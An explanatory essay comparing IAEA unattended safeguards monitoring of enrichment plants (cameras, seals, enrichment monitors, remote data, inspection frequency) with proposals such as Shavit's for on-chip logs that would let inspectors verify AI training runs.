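# From IAEA unattended monitoring to on-chip logs of AI training

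## What problem do safeguards cameras and chip logs both try to solve?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses measures called safeguards to check that countries which have promised not to build nuclear weapons are keeping that promise. Inspectors visit nuclear plants in person, and between visits they rely on cameras, electronic seals and radiation detectors, whose records they review later. Since 2023, researchers have proposed that the specialised data-centre chips used to train artificial intelligence (AI) models similarly keep a small log of their own activity, which an inspector could read weeks or months later.

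Safeguards cameras and chip logs are both meant to help inspectors find out how equipment was used while they were away. An enrichment plant can make reactor fuel and bomb material with the same machines, and a data centre can train a permitted model and a forbidden one with the same chips. Shavit (2023) pointed out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a proposal for such chip logs, that the two kinds of training differ at most in their code and data. Examining the equipment therefore reveals very little about how the owner used it, and on most days no inspector is there to watch. In 2022 the IAEA had a core group of about 275 inspectors for more than 1,300 facilities and other locations. Hiring more would not entirely solve the problem, because the standard agreement with a country obliges the agency to keep the number and length of its routine inspections to the minimum needed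 for effective safeguards (IAEA safeguards glossary, 2022).

### How one plant makes fuel or weapons material

About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the variant that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment means raising that share. A typical power reactor needs about 4%, and a weapon roughly 90%. The IAEA classifies uranium below 20% as low enriched and uranium at 20% or above as high enriched.

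The usual tool for enriching uranium is the gas centrifuge, a hollow tube that spins a gaseous uranium compound so fast that the heavier molecules concentrate near the wall. One machine separates the two kinds of uranium only slightly, so operators pipe many together in a cascade, where each stage passes slightly richer gas to the next. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) explains why a plant built to make reactor fuel can easily switch to making weapons material. Even with first-generation centrifuges, 30 to 40 stages are enough to reach weapons levels. Each machine holds only a few grams of gas, which the operator can flush out in less than an hour. The operator can then feed the plant's own low-enriched product back in at the start and begin converting it to weapons-usable uranium within days. A plant just big enough to fuel one commercial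 reactor could produce material for dozens of weapons a year.

Most of the work of enriching uranium to 90% is already done by the time it reaches 5%, the level for reactor fuel. If a plant starts with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 of them uranium-235, it has to remove about 860 of the other atoms to reach 5%, ignoring losses. To get from 5% to 90%, it has to remove only about 130 more.

The IAEA starts with a country's own declaration of what nuclear material it has, where the material is and what its plants are designed to do. Inspectors then check this declaration. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011), they count the containers, measure some of them with radiation detectors, send samples to a laboratory and compare the results with the operator's books. At an enrichment plant, they look for missing uranium and for uranium that the operator has enriched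 beyond the declared level. The agency bases its planning on 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in high-enriched form, the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could build a bomb.

### How a large model comes out of many chips

The AI models discussed here are very long lists of numbers, called weights, whose values are set by training. During training, chips run a batch of data through the model, measure the error in its output, and adjust every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced that error. They repeat this thousands or millions of times, each time with the next batch.

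A large model has too many weights to fit in one chip's memory, so the developer splits them into pieces, called weight shards, and places one on each chip. A shard may hold billions of values. The chips work on each step together, exchange their results over fast connections and update their shards before the next step begins. Each chip's memory therefore holds an up-to-date piece of the unfinished model throughout the run, which makes it a promising place to look for evidence. The developer also periodically saves a full copy of the weights to disk, called a checkpoint, so that the run can resume from there after a crash instead of starting over.

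The length of a training run depends on its size, which researchers measure in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. Shavit based his estimates on the Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, and assumed that every chip runs at full speed. At that rate, 10,000 chips would need about five months for a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but could repeat the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in about nine hours. The five-month run would still be going when inspectors visited, perhaps more than once. The nine-hour run could start in the afternoon and finish that night, and an inspector who arrived the next morning would find the same chips doing something else.

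An inspector who arrives after training might not find the product either. Enriched uranium has mass, gives off radiation and must be stored somewhere, but a finished model is a file, and as Shavit noted, its owner can copy it undetectably and run it on consumer hardware. The chips are also used for other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit found no straightforward way to tell from the chip whether a given job is AI training. These are reasons to make a record while the chips are working, since little may be left to inspect afterwards.

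### Continuity of knowledge

A good record preserves what safeguards inspectors call "continuity of knowledge" between visits. Suppose that in January inspectors visit a storeroom with 200 cylinders of low-enriched uranium. They count the cylinders, weigh and measure a sample, and conclude that the declaration is right. Before leaving, they put a numbered seal on the door and set up a camera. In April they return, check that the same seal is in place and undamaged, and review the pictures. If nobody has opened the door, the January result still holds and they don't have to measure the cylinders again.

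Suppose the seal is broken, or the camera stopped recording for six days in March. This does not prove theft, since a forklift can also break a seal, but inspectors can no longer assume that the January result still holds. The IAEA treats such an anomaly as a reason to investigate further, and settles the question by measuring the material itself.

That remedy requires access, which the agency has not had in Iran. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and inspectors have not been able to return to them since. The material they had been tracking included uranium enriched to as much as 60%, which is close to weapons grade, Al-Monitor (2026) reported. In January 2026 the IAEA (2026) told Iran that it could not reach its conclusion without new declarations and the access to verify them. By mid-November it still had not been able to verify the stockpile, according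 to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Nobody outside Iran can therefore say with confidence where all of the uranium is, although this does not show that Iran moved it. Installing cameras now would not recover the record of the months already missed.

Continuity of knowledge is harder to apply to chips. In the storeroom, it means showing that nothing happened. A chip in a data centre is meant to be in use, and its owner may switch it between lawful jobs many times between January and April. An unbroken record therefore has to show enough of what the chip did to rule out the forbidden job, without revealing the owner's trade secrets to the inspector.

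### Hashes, firmware and attestation

The chip proposals build such a record with ordinary tools of computer security. One is the hash, a short fingerprint that a mathematical function computes from a file of any size. A common function, SHA-256, turns the word "hello" into 64 characters that begin 2cf24dba. The hash of "Hello", with a capital letter, begins 185f8db3 and has no visible relation to the first. In practice, nobody can find a second file with the same hash or work back from a hash to an unknown file of any complexity. A company could therefore give an inspector the hash of a weight shard in January without revealing the weights. If the inspector asks for the shard itself in April, the company cannot substitute a harmless one, because the hashes would not match.

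In these designs, the hash is computed and stored by firmware, the low-level software that runs a device underneath whatever programs the user installs. Nvidia has already used firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics chips, an example Shavit cites. Firmware that can restrict a chip's work could also log it. To stop owners from installing a version that doesn't keep logs, the chip would accept only firmware that carries the chipmaker's digital signature.

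Remote attestation is meant to let an inspector in another country check which firmware version a chip is running. The inspector sends the chip a random number. The chip computes a hash of its firmware, adds the random number, and signs both with a secret key built into the hardware. The inspector then checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved version. The random number guards against the owner reusing an old answer, saved when the chip was still running the approved firmware.

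All of this depends on the key staying secret and the hardware staying intact, but the chip sits in the owner's building. Shavit accepted that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat both the signature check and the attestation. The proposal therefore still includes having people examine a sample of chips for physical damage, much as IAEA inspectors examine their seals.

### Deterring, revealing and stopping a breach

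A record can deter a breach by making discovery likely, and it can reveal one afterwards. Stopping a breach requires something like a lock, which neither the IAEA's cameras nor the proposed chip logs provide. Wood and colleagues write that the role of nuclear safeguards is to detect proliferation early enough for governments to step in, not to prevent it.

Deterrence is harder to demonstrate. The IAEA expects it to grow with the agency's ability to detect violations, but calls it essentially impossible to quantify. Shavit builds deterrence into the definition of the problem by assuming that a chip owner might gain from breaking the rules but will do so only if it can still appear to comply. This assumption seems fair for a company that could lose its licence or a government that wants a treaty to survive. But a log would do little to deter an owner that no longer cares about appearing compliant.

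Detecting a breach is useful only if someone can still respond to it. Wood and colleagues thought a country could switch a centrifuge plant to making weapons material before other governments agreed on a response. The problem may be worse for AI. Shavit's worked examples aim to catch a forbidden training run within 30 days of its end, but by then the weights may have been copied any number of times, and seizing the chips would not recover the copies. To find evidence while a run is still going, Shavit proposes setting the alarm at a fraction of the forbidden size and checking chips on a rolling basis. A regulator or government would still have to act on the alarm.

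How useful the record is to inspectors depends on three design questions. The first is how much the device stores, and where. A full copy of a chip's memory shows far more than a hash but takes up far more room, and a record on the owner's disk is easier for the owner to lose than one the inspector holds. The second is how anyone would notice interference, whether from a scratched casing, a failed signature or a gap in the sequence. The third is how often someone checks the record.

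A monitoring device's battery life and storage limit how long inspectors can wait between visits. The IAEA's *Surveying Safeguarded Material 24/7*, an overview of the agency's instruments, describes a portable neutron detector that can collect and store data on battery power for up to eight weeks. Inspectors who rely on it have to return within that time, however good its seals are. A chip draws its power from the data centre, so it has no battery deadline. But if its log has room for only a few weeks of entries, an inspector who comes twice a year will find most of the record overwritten.

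## How does the IAEA watch an enrichment plant between inspections?

The IAEA places its cameras, seals and enrichment monitors along the path that uranium takes through an enrichment plant. The uranium arrives in large steel cylinders as uranium hexafluoride, which is solid at room temperature and turns to gas when heated. The operator warms a cylinder at a feed station, and the gas flows through a wide pipe, called a header, into the cascades. A second header carries out the enriched product, and a third carries out the depleted remainder, known as tails. Both end at stations where the gas cools and fills new cylinders.

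*Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Inspection Frequency and Remote Monitoring Issues* (Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues, 2010) models plants of three sizes. The middle-sized plant handles about 1,640 cylinders a year, or four to five a day. An operator could cheat by removing declared uranium or enriching it beyond the declared level. It could also feed in undeclared cylinders of uranium, enrich the uranium to the ordinary reactor level and pass the product to a secret plant.

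Bookkeeping alone can't rule out any of this at a big plant. Each year the operator adds up what came in, what went out and what is still inside, and the sums never match exactly. The IAEA expects a measurement uncertainty of about 0.2%. The largest plant that Boyer and colleagues modelled takes in about 118,000 kilograms of uranium-235 a year, and 0.2% of that is 236 kilograms. The IAEA calls the 25 kilograms it plans around for high-enriched uranium a significant quantity. For low-enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment before it could be used in a bomb, a significant quantity is 75 kilograms of uranium-235. An ordinary measurement error at this plant is therefore about three significant quantities of low-enriched uranium.

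Cameras and seals can show whether anyone moved or opened something, though they don't improve the measurements. In *Containment and Surveillance*, an overview of these techniques, Richter read the safeguards agreements as making them auxiliary to accounting, because they detect anomalies, not diversion itself. Richter also argued that the techniques matter more in plants with large throughput, where accounting is less likely to reveal a loss.

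### Cameras and the space their pictures need

The IAEA's cameras take still pictures at intervals, which uses less battery power than continuous filming and makes the record easier to process and analyse. The IAEA sets the interval so that a camera takes at least two pictures of any moving item, because inspectors need two to tell which way it went.

The interval between a camera's pictures has to be well below the time that the fastest possible removal would take. If a forklift needs four minutes to carry a cylinder across the camera's view, a camera that takes a picture every two minutes will record the cylinder at least twice, but one that takes a picture every three and a half minutes may record it only once. In 2016 the IAEA gave a range from one second to ten minutes or more, with shorter intervals at enrichment plants and longer ones in storage areas where nobody can move the material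 without a crane.

The interval between pictures also determines how soon the memory fills. The ALIS, a common single-camera unit in the IAEA's 2011 handbook, could hold up to 150,000 images on a two-gigabyte card, depending on the compression, or about 13 kilobytes per image. At that capacity, a card lasts 104 days at one picture a minute. The agency tested its unattended monitoring systems for at least 90 days before installing them, because inspectors typically left them alone for about that long, so one picture a minute left a margin of two weeks. The same card would last 17 days at one picture every ten seconds, and less than 42 hours at one a second.

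This was already a large improvement on film. The Minolta film cameras that the IAEA adopted in the 1970s held at most 7,200 frames, enough for one picture every 18 minutes over 90 days. Richter recalls that inspectors sometimes had to develop the film in their hotel bathtubs.

Another way to save space is to record only when something happens. The camera can compare each new image with the last and keep it if the scene has changed, or it can wait for a signal from a radiation detector or an electronic seal. According to Richter, such triggers can cut the number of recordings up to twentyfold. On a fixed timer, the ALIS camera must wait 52 seconds between pictures for its card to last 90 days. With a twentyfold saving, it could check the scene every 2.6 seconds and the card would last just as long. But a movement too slight to set off the trigger would not be recorded.

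The digital module inside these cameras compresses each image, attaches a cryptographic signature and encrypts it. The signature lets inspectors check that the image came from that camera and that nobody has altered it, while encryption keeps outsiders from viewing it. The module also stores the images inside the housing, even if the camera is sending them elsewhere, so a cut cable doesn't destroy the record. In the next generation of cameras, from 2012, a sealed core contains the optical sensor, the critical electronics and the secret keys, so outside contractors can replace other parts without compromising the data. By August 2025 the IAEA had almost finished moving to newer camera modules.

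But a signature doesn't prove that the camera was pointing at the real room. If someone placed a photograph in front of the lens, the camera would sign an image of the photograph. In 2011 the IAEA was developing a laser range finder to counter this kind of tampering. A more ordinary problem is that somebody turns off the lights. Dark pictures are inconclusive, so the agency has a battery-powered lamp for places where the lighting might fail.

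An inspector then has to review the images. At one second each, 150,000 images from a single camera would take almost 42 hours. Review software checks the signatures, decrypts the images and picks out those in which something changed. The inspector then compares these with what the operator said it was doing at the time. More recently, the IAEA has added deep-learning software that recognises objects in the images. By mid-2025 it had authorised the software for seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan, and the IAEA reported that the software had substantially reduced review time.

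### Seals that record an opening

The IAEA has used the metal cap seal since 1966. It is a modified version of a US tax authority seal, according to *Containment and Surveillance* (2013), a set of training slides from Sandia National Laboratories. An inspector threads a wire through the lid of a container or the door of a cabinet and fastens both ends inside a small metal cap. Before the seal goes out, technicians record an image of the random scratches and smears of solder inside the cap. At a later visit, an inspector replaces the seal and brings the old one back to Vienna, where staff compare it with that image. A forger would have to reproduce the scratches, which is much harder than copying a serial number.

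This makes the seal cheap and simple, but nobody knows whether it was genuine until after the inspector has left the plant. The IAEA checked about 20,000 metal cap seals a year around 2011. In 2025 it reported that it was gradually replacing them with a passive seal that inspectors can verify on the spot.

Someone could cut a hole in the back of a cabinet and weld it shut again without disturbing the seal on the door, so inspectors have to examine the container and the wire as well as the seal. Sandia National Laboratories considered this a complex problem that still received too little attention, partly because the containers belong to the operator. For cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, the IAEA has used a laser that maps tiny irregularities in the steel, which differ from one cylinder to the next. An inspector scans the feed cylinders that the operator intends to use over the coming months,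 and a fixed scanner then identifies each one as it moves through the plant, so the operator can't easily swap in another cylinder with the same number painted on it.

Electronic seals also record when someone opened the door. The Electronic Optical Sealing System (EOSS) replaces the wire with a loop of optical fibre and sends a pulse of light around it about every 125 milliseconds. If the light stops arriving, the seal records the date, the time and how long the loop stays open. To defeat the seal, someone would have to cut the fibre and splice in a bypass between two pulses. The fibre is 0.009 millimetres thick, and in 2011 the IAEA knew of no method fast enough.

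An intruder might attack the electronics instead. Small switches monitor the EOSS housing, and a foil of very fine wires lining the inside detects drilling. If anyone breaks in, the seal erases the secret keys it uses to authenticate its data. It can then no longer produce a valid response to an inspector's reader, and nobody can use the keys to forge one. A separate emergency battery, which lasts about ten years, ensures there is always enough power to erase them. The EOSS is therefore tamper-responding as well as tamper-evident, whereas the metal cap seal only shows visible signs of interference.

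The log needs little space, but it must not fill up before the next inspection. The VACOSS, an older electronic seal, could store ten time-stamped events involving the fibre. If operators opened and closed a door once a day, and the seal counted both as events, its memory would fill in five days. According to Sandia National Laboratories, the IAEA asked in 1998 for future seals to store at least 1,000 events, enough for 500 days at the same door. Each event needed its own serial number, so that a missing entry would leave a gap in the sequence. The agency also wanted keys of at least 128 bits and a battery life of over two years.

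The IAEA states in its handbook that these seals provide no physical protection and were never intended to. An operator can cut a metal cap seal with ordinary tools at any time, but will have to explain it afterwards. Plant staff are allowed to attach or detach certain electronic seals themselves, and inspectors later compare the recorded times with the work the operator declared.

The IAEA has an independent body look for weaknesses in every type of seal before using it. Where the material is hard to reach and a diversion seems credible, the agency often installs two devices that fail in different ways, such as a seal and a camera. It is replacing the EOSS with the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal, which it says was in use at eight facilities in four countries by mid-2025.

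### Measuring enrichment in the pipe

Even when no inspector is present, the IAEA can measure how enriched the gas is as it leaves the cascades. A camera can show that a cylinder left the plant, but not how enriched its contents are.

Uranium-235 gives off gamma rays with a characteristic energy of 186 kiloelectronvolts, which pass through the pipe wall, so a detector outside can count them. A thin stream of highly enriched gas can give the same count as a dense stream of low-enriched gas, so working out the enrichment also requires measuring how much gas is in the pipe.

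The Continuous Enrichment Monitor, or CEMO, solved this with a small radioactive source that shines X-rays through the product header. The more gas in the pipe, the more X-rays it absorbs. CEMO calculates the enrichment from the two readings, but it gives the inspectorate only a yes or no on whether the product is low-enriched. Twice a day it sends its state-of-health data, along with an alarm if it can't confirm that the uranium is low-enriched or if part of the system has failed. This alarm design is sensible because it never treats a failed detector as confirmation that the uranium is low-enriched.

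The yes-or-no answer also reveals very little about how the operator runs the plant. However, uranium at 4% and uranium at 15% get the same answer because both are low-enriched, although the second is much closer to weapons grade.

The newer Online Enrichment Monitor, or OLEM, calculates the actual enrichment level. It counts gamma rays with a sodium iodide crystal, as CEMO does, but uses pressure and temperature sensors to work out the total amount of gas. For example, if the gamma rays correspond to 4 grams of uranium-235 in a section of pipe, and the pressure and temperature show that the section holds 100 grams of uranium, the enrichment is 4%. OLEM repeats the measurement continuously and either stores the results or sends them to Vienna. Sealed boxes protect its components, special tubing connects the boxes, and a special paint is meant to make tampering noticeable.

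The IAEA first used OLEM at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in January 2016, as the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six other countries took effect. The deal limited Iran to an enrichment level of 3.67% in return for sanctions relief. CEMO's yes-or-no check would have been of little help in monitoring that limit, because it would have passed uranium at 5% or 10% as readily as at 3.67%. The IAEA also expected to need fewer samples with continuous measurement, and planned to install OLEM at centrifuge plants in other countries.

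A monitor of this kind still depends on the host country's cooperation. Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Affirms Reinstalling Surveillance Cameras in Iran* reported that the IAEA had no access to camera footage from Iran after February 2021. In June 2026, the IAEA (2026) told its Board of Governors that it had stopped all field verification in the country in February 2026.

Measuring the gas in the headers doesn't show whether the right amount of uranium ends up in the right cylinders. Boyer and colleagues therefore considered combining an enrichment monitor with the operator's own scales, whose readings the IAEA would authenticate. This would measure everything that passed through the plant, though less precisely than a laboratory. For a 50% chance of detecting a diversion at the largest plant they considered, inspectors working in the usual way had to send 356 samples a year to the laboratory, compared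 with 58 under the combined system. Instrument measurements rose from 925 to 1,223, but they would no longer require an inspector to stand beside each cylinder.

The calculation assumes that the instruments work as well as their designers hoped. Boyer and colleagues also noted that someone would have to check that the cylinder on the scales was the one that had been connected to the pipe. In 2025 the IAEA reported that the United States had since handed over a system that measures the enrichment and uranium-235 mass of cylinders without an inspector present.

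### Sending the records to Vienna

Inspectors can collect all these records when they visit, or the equipment can send them. Remote data transmission has been routine at the IAEA since 1997. In an early trial at the Mochovce nuclear power plant in Slovakia, cameras took a picture every five minutes, and the agency downloaded the images and electronic seal data by satellite once a day, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The number of connected systems grew from 6 in 1999 to 233 in 2010, according to the IAEA's handbook. By then, a connection typically cost about as much per month as home internet access.

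The IAEA checks the condition of its monitoring equipment more often than it reviews what the equipment records. Each night, its computers collect state-of-health data from the remote systems, such as battery charge, temperature, faults, remaining storage and signs of tampering. Technicians review this data daily, though they may take up to three working days. Inspectors review the pictures, seal records and radiation measurements every few weeks, depending on the arrangement with the plant. Only this second group may support a conclusion about whether the plant is complying. The agency can therefore learn within a day that a camera has failed, but may not discover for several weeks that a working camera recorded something suspicious.

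A failed camera is urgent because inspectors can't recover the pictures it didn't take. If technicians know about a weak battery early enough, they can often prevent a gap in the record. Sometimes they can fix a fault remotely from Vienna.

Data sent to Vienna pass through cables and networks that the IAEA doesn't control. The signature on each record therefore also covers a timestamp or counter, so that nobody can substitute last week's picture for today's. Sandia National Laboratories recommended signing data at the sensor. Where a detector can't do this, the unsigned signal has to travel to the cabinet through a metal conduit that inspectors examine for damage, though Sandia thought a better method was needed.

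Countries have their own reasons to want the data kept secure. The Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access to information and places, obliges the IAEA to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets. The agency's policy on remote data transmission gives a country the right to know what kind of information leaves the plant and to have it encrypted. The IAEA stores the data as "safeguards confidential".

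The IAEA also withholds some of its own data from the operator. If the operator knew exactly what an instrument had measured and how large its errors were, it could repeatedly remove small amounts of material and adjust its declarations to stay within the margin of error. Data about whether the equipment is working can also be sensitive. A message that the backup battery has failed would help an attacker choose when to cut the main power, so it has to stay secret until somebody repairs the battery.

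Operators worried that frequent transmission would let outsiders follow how a plant was running from day to day. Boyer and colleagues described a possible compromise in which the plant would send Vienna only a green, yellow, orange or red status signal each day, and the detailed data less often. Red would mean that so much data was missing that inspectors could no longer verify any of the material. Boyer and colleagues acknowledged that a green signal does not give inspectors the data they need to confirm that the instruments worked.

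Most of the equipment figures above come from the 2011 handbook, and the scale of the system has changed only moderately since. In 2009 the IAEA had 1,133 cameras in place and verified about 28,200 seals. In 2023 it maintained 1,376 cameras, verified 26,000 seals and received remote data from 165 facilities. The number of facilities isn't comparable with the 233 connected systems of 2010, because one facility can have several systems.

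### How often someone has to look

The IAEA's safeguards glossary sets goals for how quickly the agency should be able to detect a diversion. The goal is one month for high-enriched uranium and separated plutonium, which could go into a weapon with little further work. It is three months for the same materials in spent reactor fuel, because someone would first have to extract them from highly radioactive waste, and one year for low-enriched and natural uranium. According to a text before its Board of Governors (IAEA, 2026), the agency had been unable to verify Iran's enriched uranium for nearly a year, and verification was "long overdue according to standard safeguards practice".

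A plant that makes reactor fuel contains only material in the one-year category, as long as the operator keeps to its declaration. But the operator could use the same centrifuges to make high-enriched uranium within days or weeks, so a yearly check would come too late. The enrichment monitor on the product header would detect this only if the gas went through that pipe, and the operator could rearrange the pipework inside the cascade hall to draw off the high-enriched uranium somewhere else.

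Inspectors therefore need to see inside the hall, which also contains the operator's most valuable secrets. In the early 1980s, countries with centrifuge technology and the international inspectorates worked out a compromise called the Hexapartite Safeguards Project. It gave inspectors "limited-frequency unannounced access" to the cascade halls of plants that declare an enrichment level of 5% or less. Inspectors can look at the pipework, take radiation measurements, wipe surfaces for traces of uranium and check seals. The operator doesn't know when they will come, but the limit on visits restricts how much inspectors can learn about the technology.

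Unannounced inspections are more likely to catch cheating the longer it takes. Suppose inspectors make 12 visits a year on random, independent dates. If the operator needs 25 days to produce the material and restore the pipework, the chance that at least one visit falls in that period is about 57%. If the operator needs only five days, the chance is 15%. Boyer and colleagues concluded that unannounced visits are a workable way to detect the production of high-enriched uranium only if making one significant quantity takes about 20 to 30 days, which is likely only at small plants. For large plants, they favoured instruments that run continuously.

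Even a surprise inspection gives the operator a little warning. Sandia National Laboratories noted that when ABACC, the agency through which Brazil and Argentina inspect each other's nuclear plants, announces an inspection, up to two hours can pass before inspectors reach the place they want to see. ABACC monitors that place during the delay with cameras that take pictures at short intervals.

The Hexapartite approach also didn't deal with uranium that an operator feeds into the plant without declaring it. The IAEA later added random inspections and an electronic "mailbox" for declarations. The operator reports its cylinders to the mailbox before it knows whether an inspector will come to check them. If the operator leaves some out, an inspector may find them in the plant when it is too late to add them to the record unnoticed.

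Boyer and colleagues tried to work out how much missing data the IAEA could tolerate when continuously running instruments fail. In their scenario, the equipment sends its records once a week or once a month, and one complete failure erases everything since the last transmission. A lost week covers about one significant quantity of low-enriched product at the smallest plant and more than 16 at the largest. If the plant's output is uncertain by 10%, the operator of the largest plant could make more than one significant quantity in that week without declaring it. Monthly transmission would leave about 80 product cylinders unverified after one failure, compared with 19 for weekly transmission.

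Inspectors can recover some of this loss by measuring the product and tails, if the operator has to keep its full cylinders until the IAEA confirms that the data are in order. The feed is harder to reconstruct because its cylinders are empty by then. Boyer and colleagues tentatively put the longest tolerable loss at one month a year for a small plant and one week for a large one. They thought the IAEA should send inspectors unannounced if the failed instruments included the enrichment monitor on the product header.

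The IAEA reported in 2025 that the availability of its cameras, electronic seals and unattended instruments exceeded 99.9%. It bases this figure on the number of failures per use, so the figure doesn't show how long each failure lasted. At a large enrichment plant, one two-week failure could matter more than a dozen fixed overnight. The agency also credits the equipment with helping to maintain continuity of knowledge at facilities in Ukraine during the war, when inspectors could not easily visit.

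### Storage, tampering and checks by instrument

| Instrument | What it stores | How tampering shows | When someone checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALIS camera | Up to 150,000 images on 2 GB, or 104 days at one a minute | Invalid signatures, missing or dark images | On visits, typically about 90 days apart in 2011 |
| Metal cap seal | No log, only the unique marks inside the cap | Damaged wire or cap, or marks that don't match the earlier image | At headquarters, after an inspector removes it |
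| EOSS electronic seal | Time, date and duration of each opening | Interrupted light pulses; erased keys if someone opens the housing | On visits or by remote query |
| CEMO enrichment monitor | Yes/no result on low enrichment | Alarm if it can't confirm low enrichment or has a fault | Messages twice a day |
| OLEM enrichment monitor | Continuous enrichment readings, unless it sends them directly | Damage to sealed boxes, tubing or special paint | In real time if connected, otherwise on visits |
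| Systems with remote data transmission | Copies of records in Vienna | Invalid signatures, repeated records, tamper warnings | State-of-health data nightly; inspectors' review every few weeks |

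## How much did the AI proposals take from nuclear safeguards?

The chip proposals took their political model from nuclear safeguards. IAEA practice shaped their ideas about who should inspect, how to keep track of chips and why rival governments might agree. The design of the log comes mostly from computer security and machine-learning research, although the log does much the same job as a safeguards camera.

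### What Shavit borrowed

Shavit's March 2023 paper begins with the fact that a centrifuge can be used for nuclear power or nuclear weapons. Governments responded with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970, and gave the IAEA the job of verifying it. Shavit argues that the world therefore already has a system for telling permitted from forbidden uses of the same equipment, even though such a system may sound infeasible. Shavit credits this system with helping to limit nuclear weapons to nine countries while 33 have nuclear power. These numbers can't show how many countries would have built weapons without inspections.

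Shavit also cites the START treaties, under which Russia let American inspectors make random checks of its missiles in return for certainty about American ones. The treaties are a precedent for accepting strict monitoring, but the two countries, not the IAEA, ran the inspections.

The other borrowings concern how an inspectorate would work. Shavit wants a group of governments to track chips on behalf of everyone else, as the IAEA inspects for its member states. Cameras could watch key machines in chip factories, an idea Shavit takes from Baker's companion study, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). Inspectors would keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does, so that a developer who fakes the records of a training run can't know which tests the faked records must pass. Shavit also compares the scheme to nuclear agreements because both depend on the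 inspected party's continuing consent.

None of this explains why a chip should save copies of the weights in its memory. Shavit never derives these weight snapshots from the IAEA's cameras or seals, in the main text or the four appendices. The appendices mention the agency only once, as an example to follow for finding undeclared data centres if people learn to train large models on consumer chips.

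The main technical inspiration for Shavit's proposal is Proof-of-Learning, a 2021 method for settling disputes over who trained a model. The trainer keeps a record of the data, settings and intermediate checkpoints, which an impostor would struggle to fake. Shavit adapted it to a different problem, in which the chip owner did train the model but may want to hide how. Shavit also took from cryptography the idea of an owner who cheats only if it can still appear honest, and cites research on microprocessors for tamper-evident chip packaging.

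Two of Shavit's numbers do match the IAEA's. Shavit's worked examples use a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days of its end. According to Baker, the IAEA also aims for a 90% chance of detecting diversions of the most sensitive material, and its time limit for high-enriched uranium is one month. But Shavit doesn't link either number to the IAEA's, and both are common round numbers.

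### An earlier proposal that worked more like a seal

Two years before Shavit, Mittelsteadt's *AI Verification* (2021) proposed ways to keep a record of military systems, such as drones, between inspections. One aim was to check that a drone couldn't open fire without a human decision. An inspection gives only short-lived assurance, because the owner can change the software as soon as the inspector leaves. Mittelsteadt therefore suggested that inspectors keep a hash of the approved code and compare it with a new hash at the next visit. A device on the drone could also hash the code from time to time and broadcast the result. A separate sensor could monitor the electromagnetic radiation from the drone's electronics and raise an alarm if the pattern changed.

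These ideas closely resemble the IAEA's seals, remote data transmission and unattended detectors, but Mittelsteadt cites no IAEA model for them. They are probably alike because the ideas and the IAEA's tools are both meant to preserve continuity of knowledge.

The drone is easier to check because its approved software should stay the same, so a changed hash is a warning, like a broken seal. During training, two hashes from the same chip will differ even if the owner follows every rule, so the log also needs an explanation of how the weights changed between them. Shavit cites Mittelsteadt's report only among works on whether AI arms control is feasible and desirable.

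Other early work drew on arms control more broadly. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) cited a United Nations survey of methods for verifying nuclear disarmament. In CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth compared attempts to control weapons, from ancient bans on poison to modern treaties. They found that agreements are more feasible when the limits are clear, states can comply and check each other's compliance, and only a few countries have to take part. They also noted that the openness that reassures a rival may reveal a country's own weaknesses, which is also a problem for chip logs.

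### Baker's study of the nuclear record

Baker's study, published in April 2023, examines in detail what lessons nuclear verification might offer for AI. Baker did most of the work as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team. The study covers the NPT, five regional treaties that ban nuclear weapons, and special agreements with North Korea and Iran. It also covers US agreements with the Soviet Union and later Russia, from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010, and four treaties that ban some or all nuclear tests.

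Baker found no known major failure in the strongest widely used system for each kind of agreement. For non-proliferation, that system is IAEA safeguards with the Additional Protocol. For American and Russian weapons, it is the on-site inspections under the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles, START I and New START. For nuclear tests, it is a worldwide network of 300 sensor stations, which detected all six of North Korea's known tests.

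This is encouraging, but these systems have faced few serious attempts to cheat. Baker calls the Additional Protocol nearly untested against secret weapons work, because no country is known to have tried to build or run a secret enrichment plant or similar facility while applying it. In the one alleged case of serious secret cheating on the missile treaties, the United States accused Russia about five years after Russia began developing a banned missile. Baker tentatively considers this adequate, since Russia had reportedly deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles five years after the accusation. A violation that stayed secret would not appear in the record. The study also predates the IAEA's loss of access to Iran's bombed sites in 2025, a breakdown that a count of missed violations doesn't capture.

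Under the older safeguards system, without the Additional Protocol, the IAEA failed to notice secret nuclear facilities that Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built. Iraq came close to making a weapon, partly in buildings next to ones that inspectors visited, and other governments learned the full extent of this work only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. Negotiators had not designed the system to find such facilities. According to the experts Baker cites, they expected intelligence agencies to report secret plants and thought most countries would find it too difficult to build a complete one.

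By contrast, Baker found no case in which a country tried to divert enough material for a bomb from a facility under these safeguards. Perhaps the cameras and seals deterred countries from trying, or perhaps a secret site was easier. Either way, chip logs face a similar danger, because even a perfect log covers only the chips that inspectors know about. The IAEA investigated hidden facilities in four countries, and in three of them the lead came mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies.

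Baker concluded that AI agreements would need two preparations. Researchers would have to develop affordable, attack-resistant ways to check a chip's compliance without exposing its owner's secrets. Governments would also have to set up a limited verification system early, with powers they could extend later. Nuclear verification grew in this way, with the IAEA starting with research reactors, then covering all declared facilities, and gaining wider powers to look for undeclared ones only in the 1990s. With both preparations, Baker argues, the main foreseeable problems would be no worse than those that governments managed in nuclear arms control.

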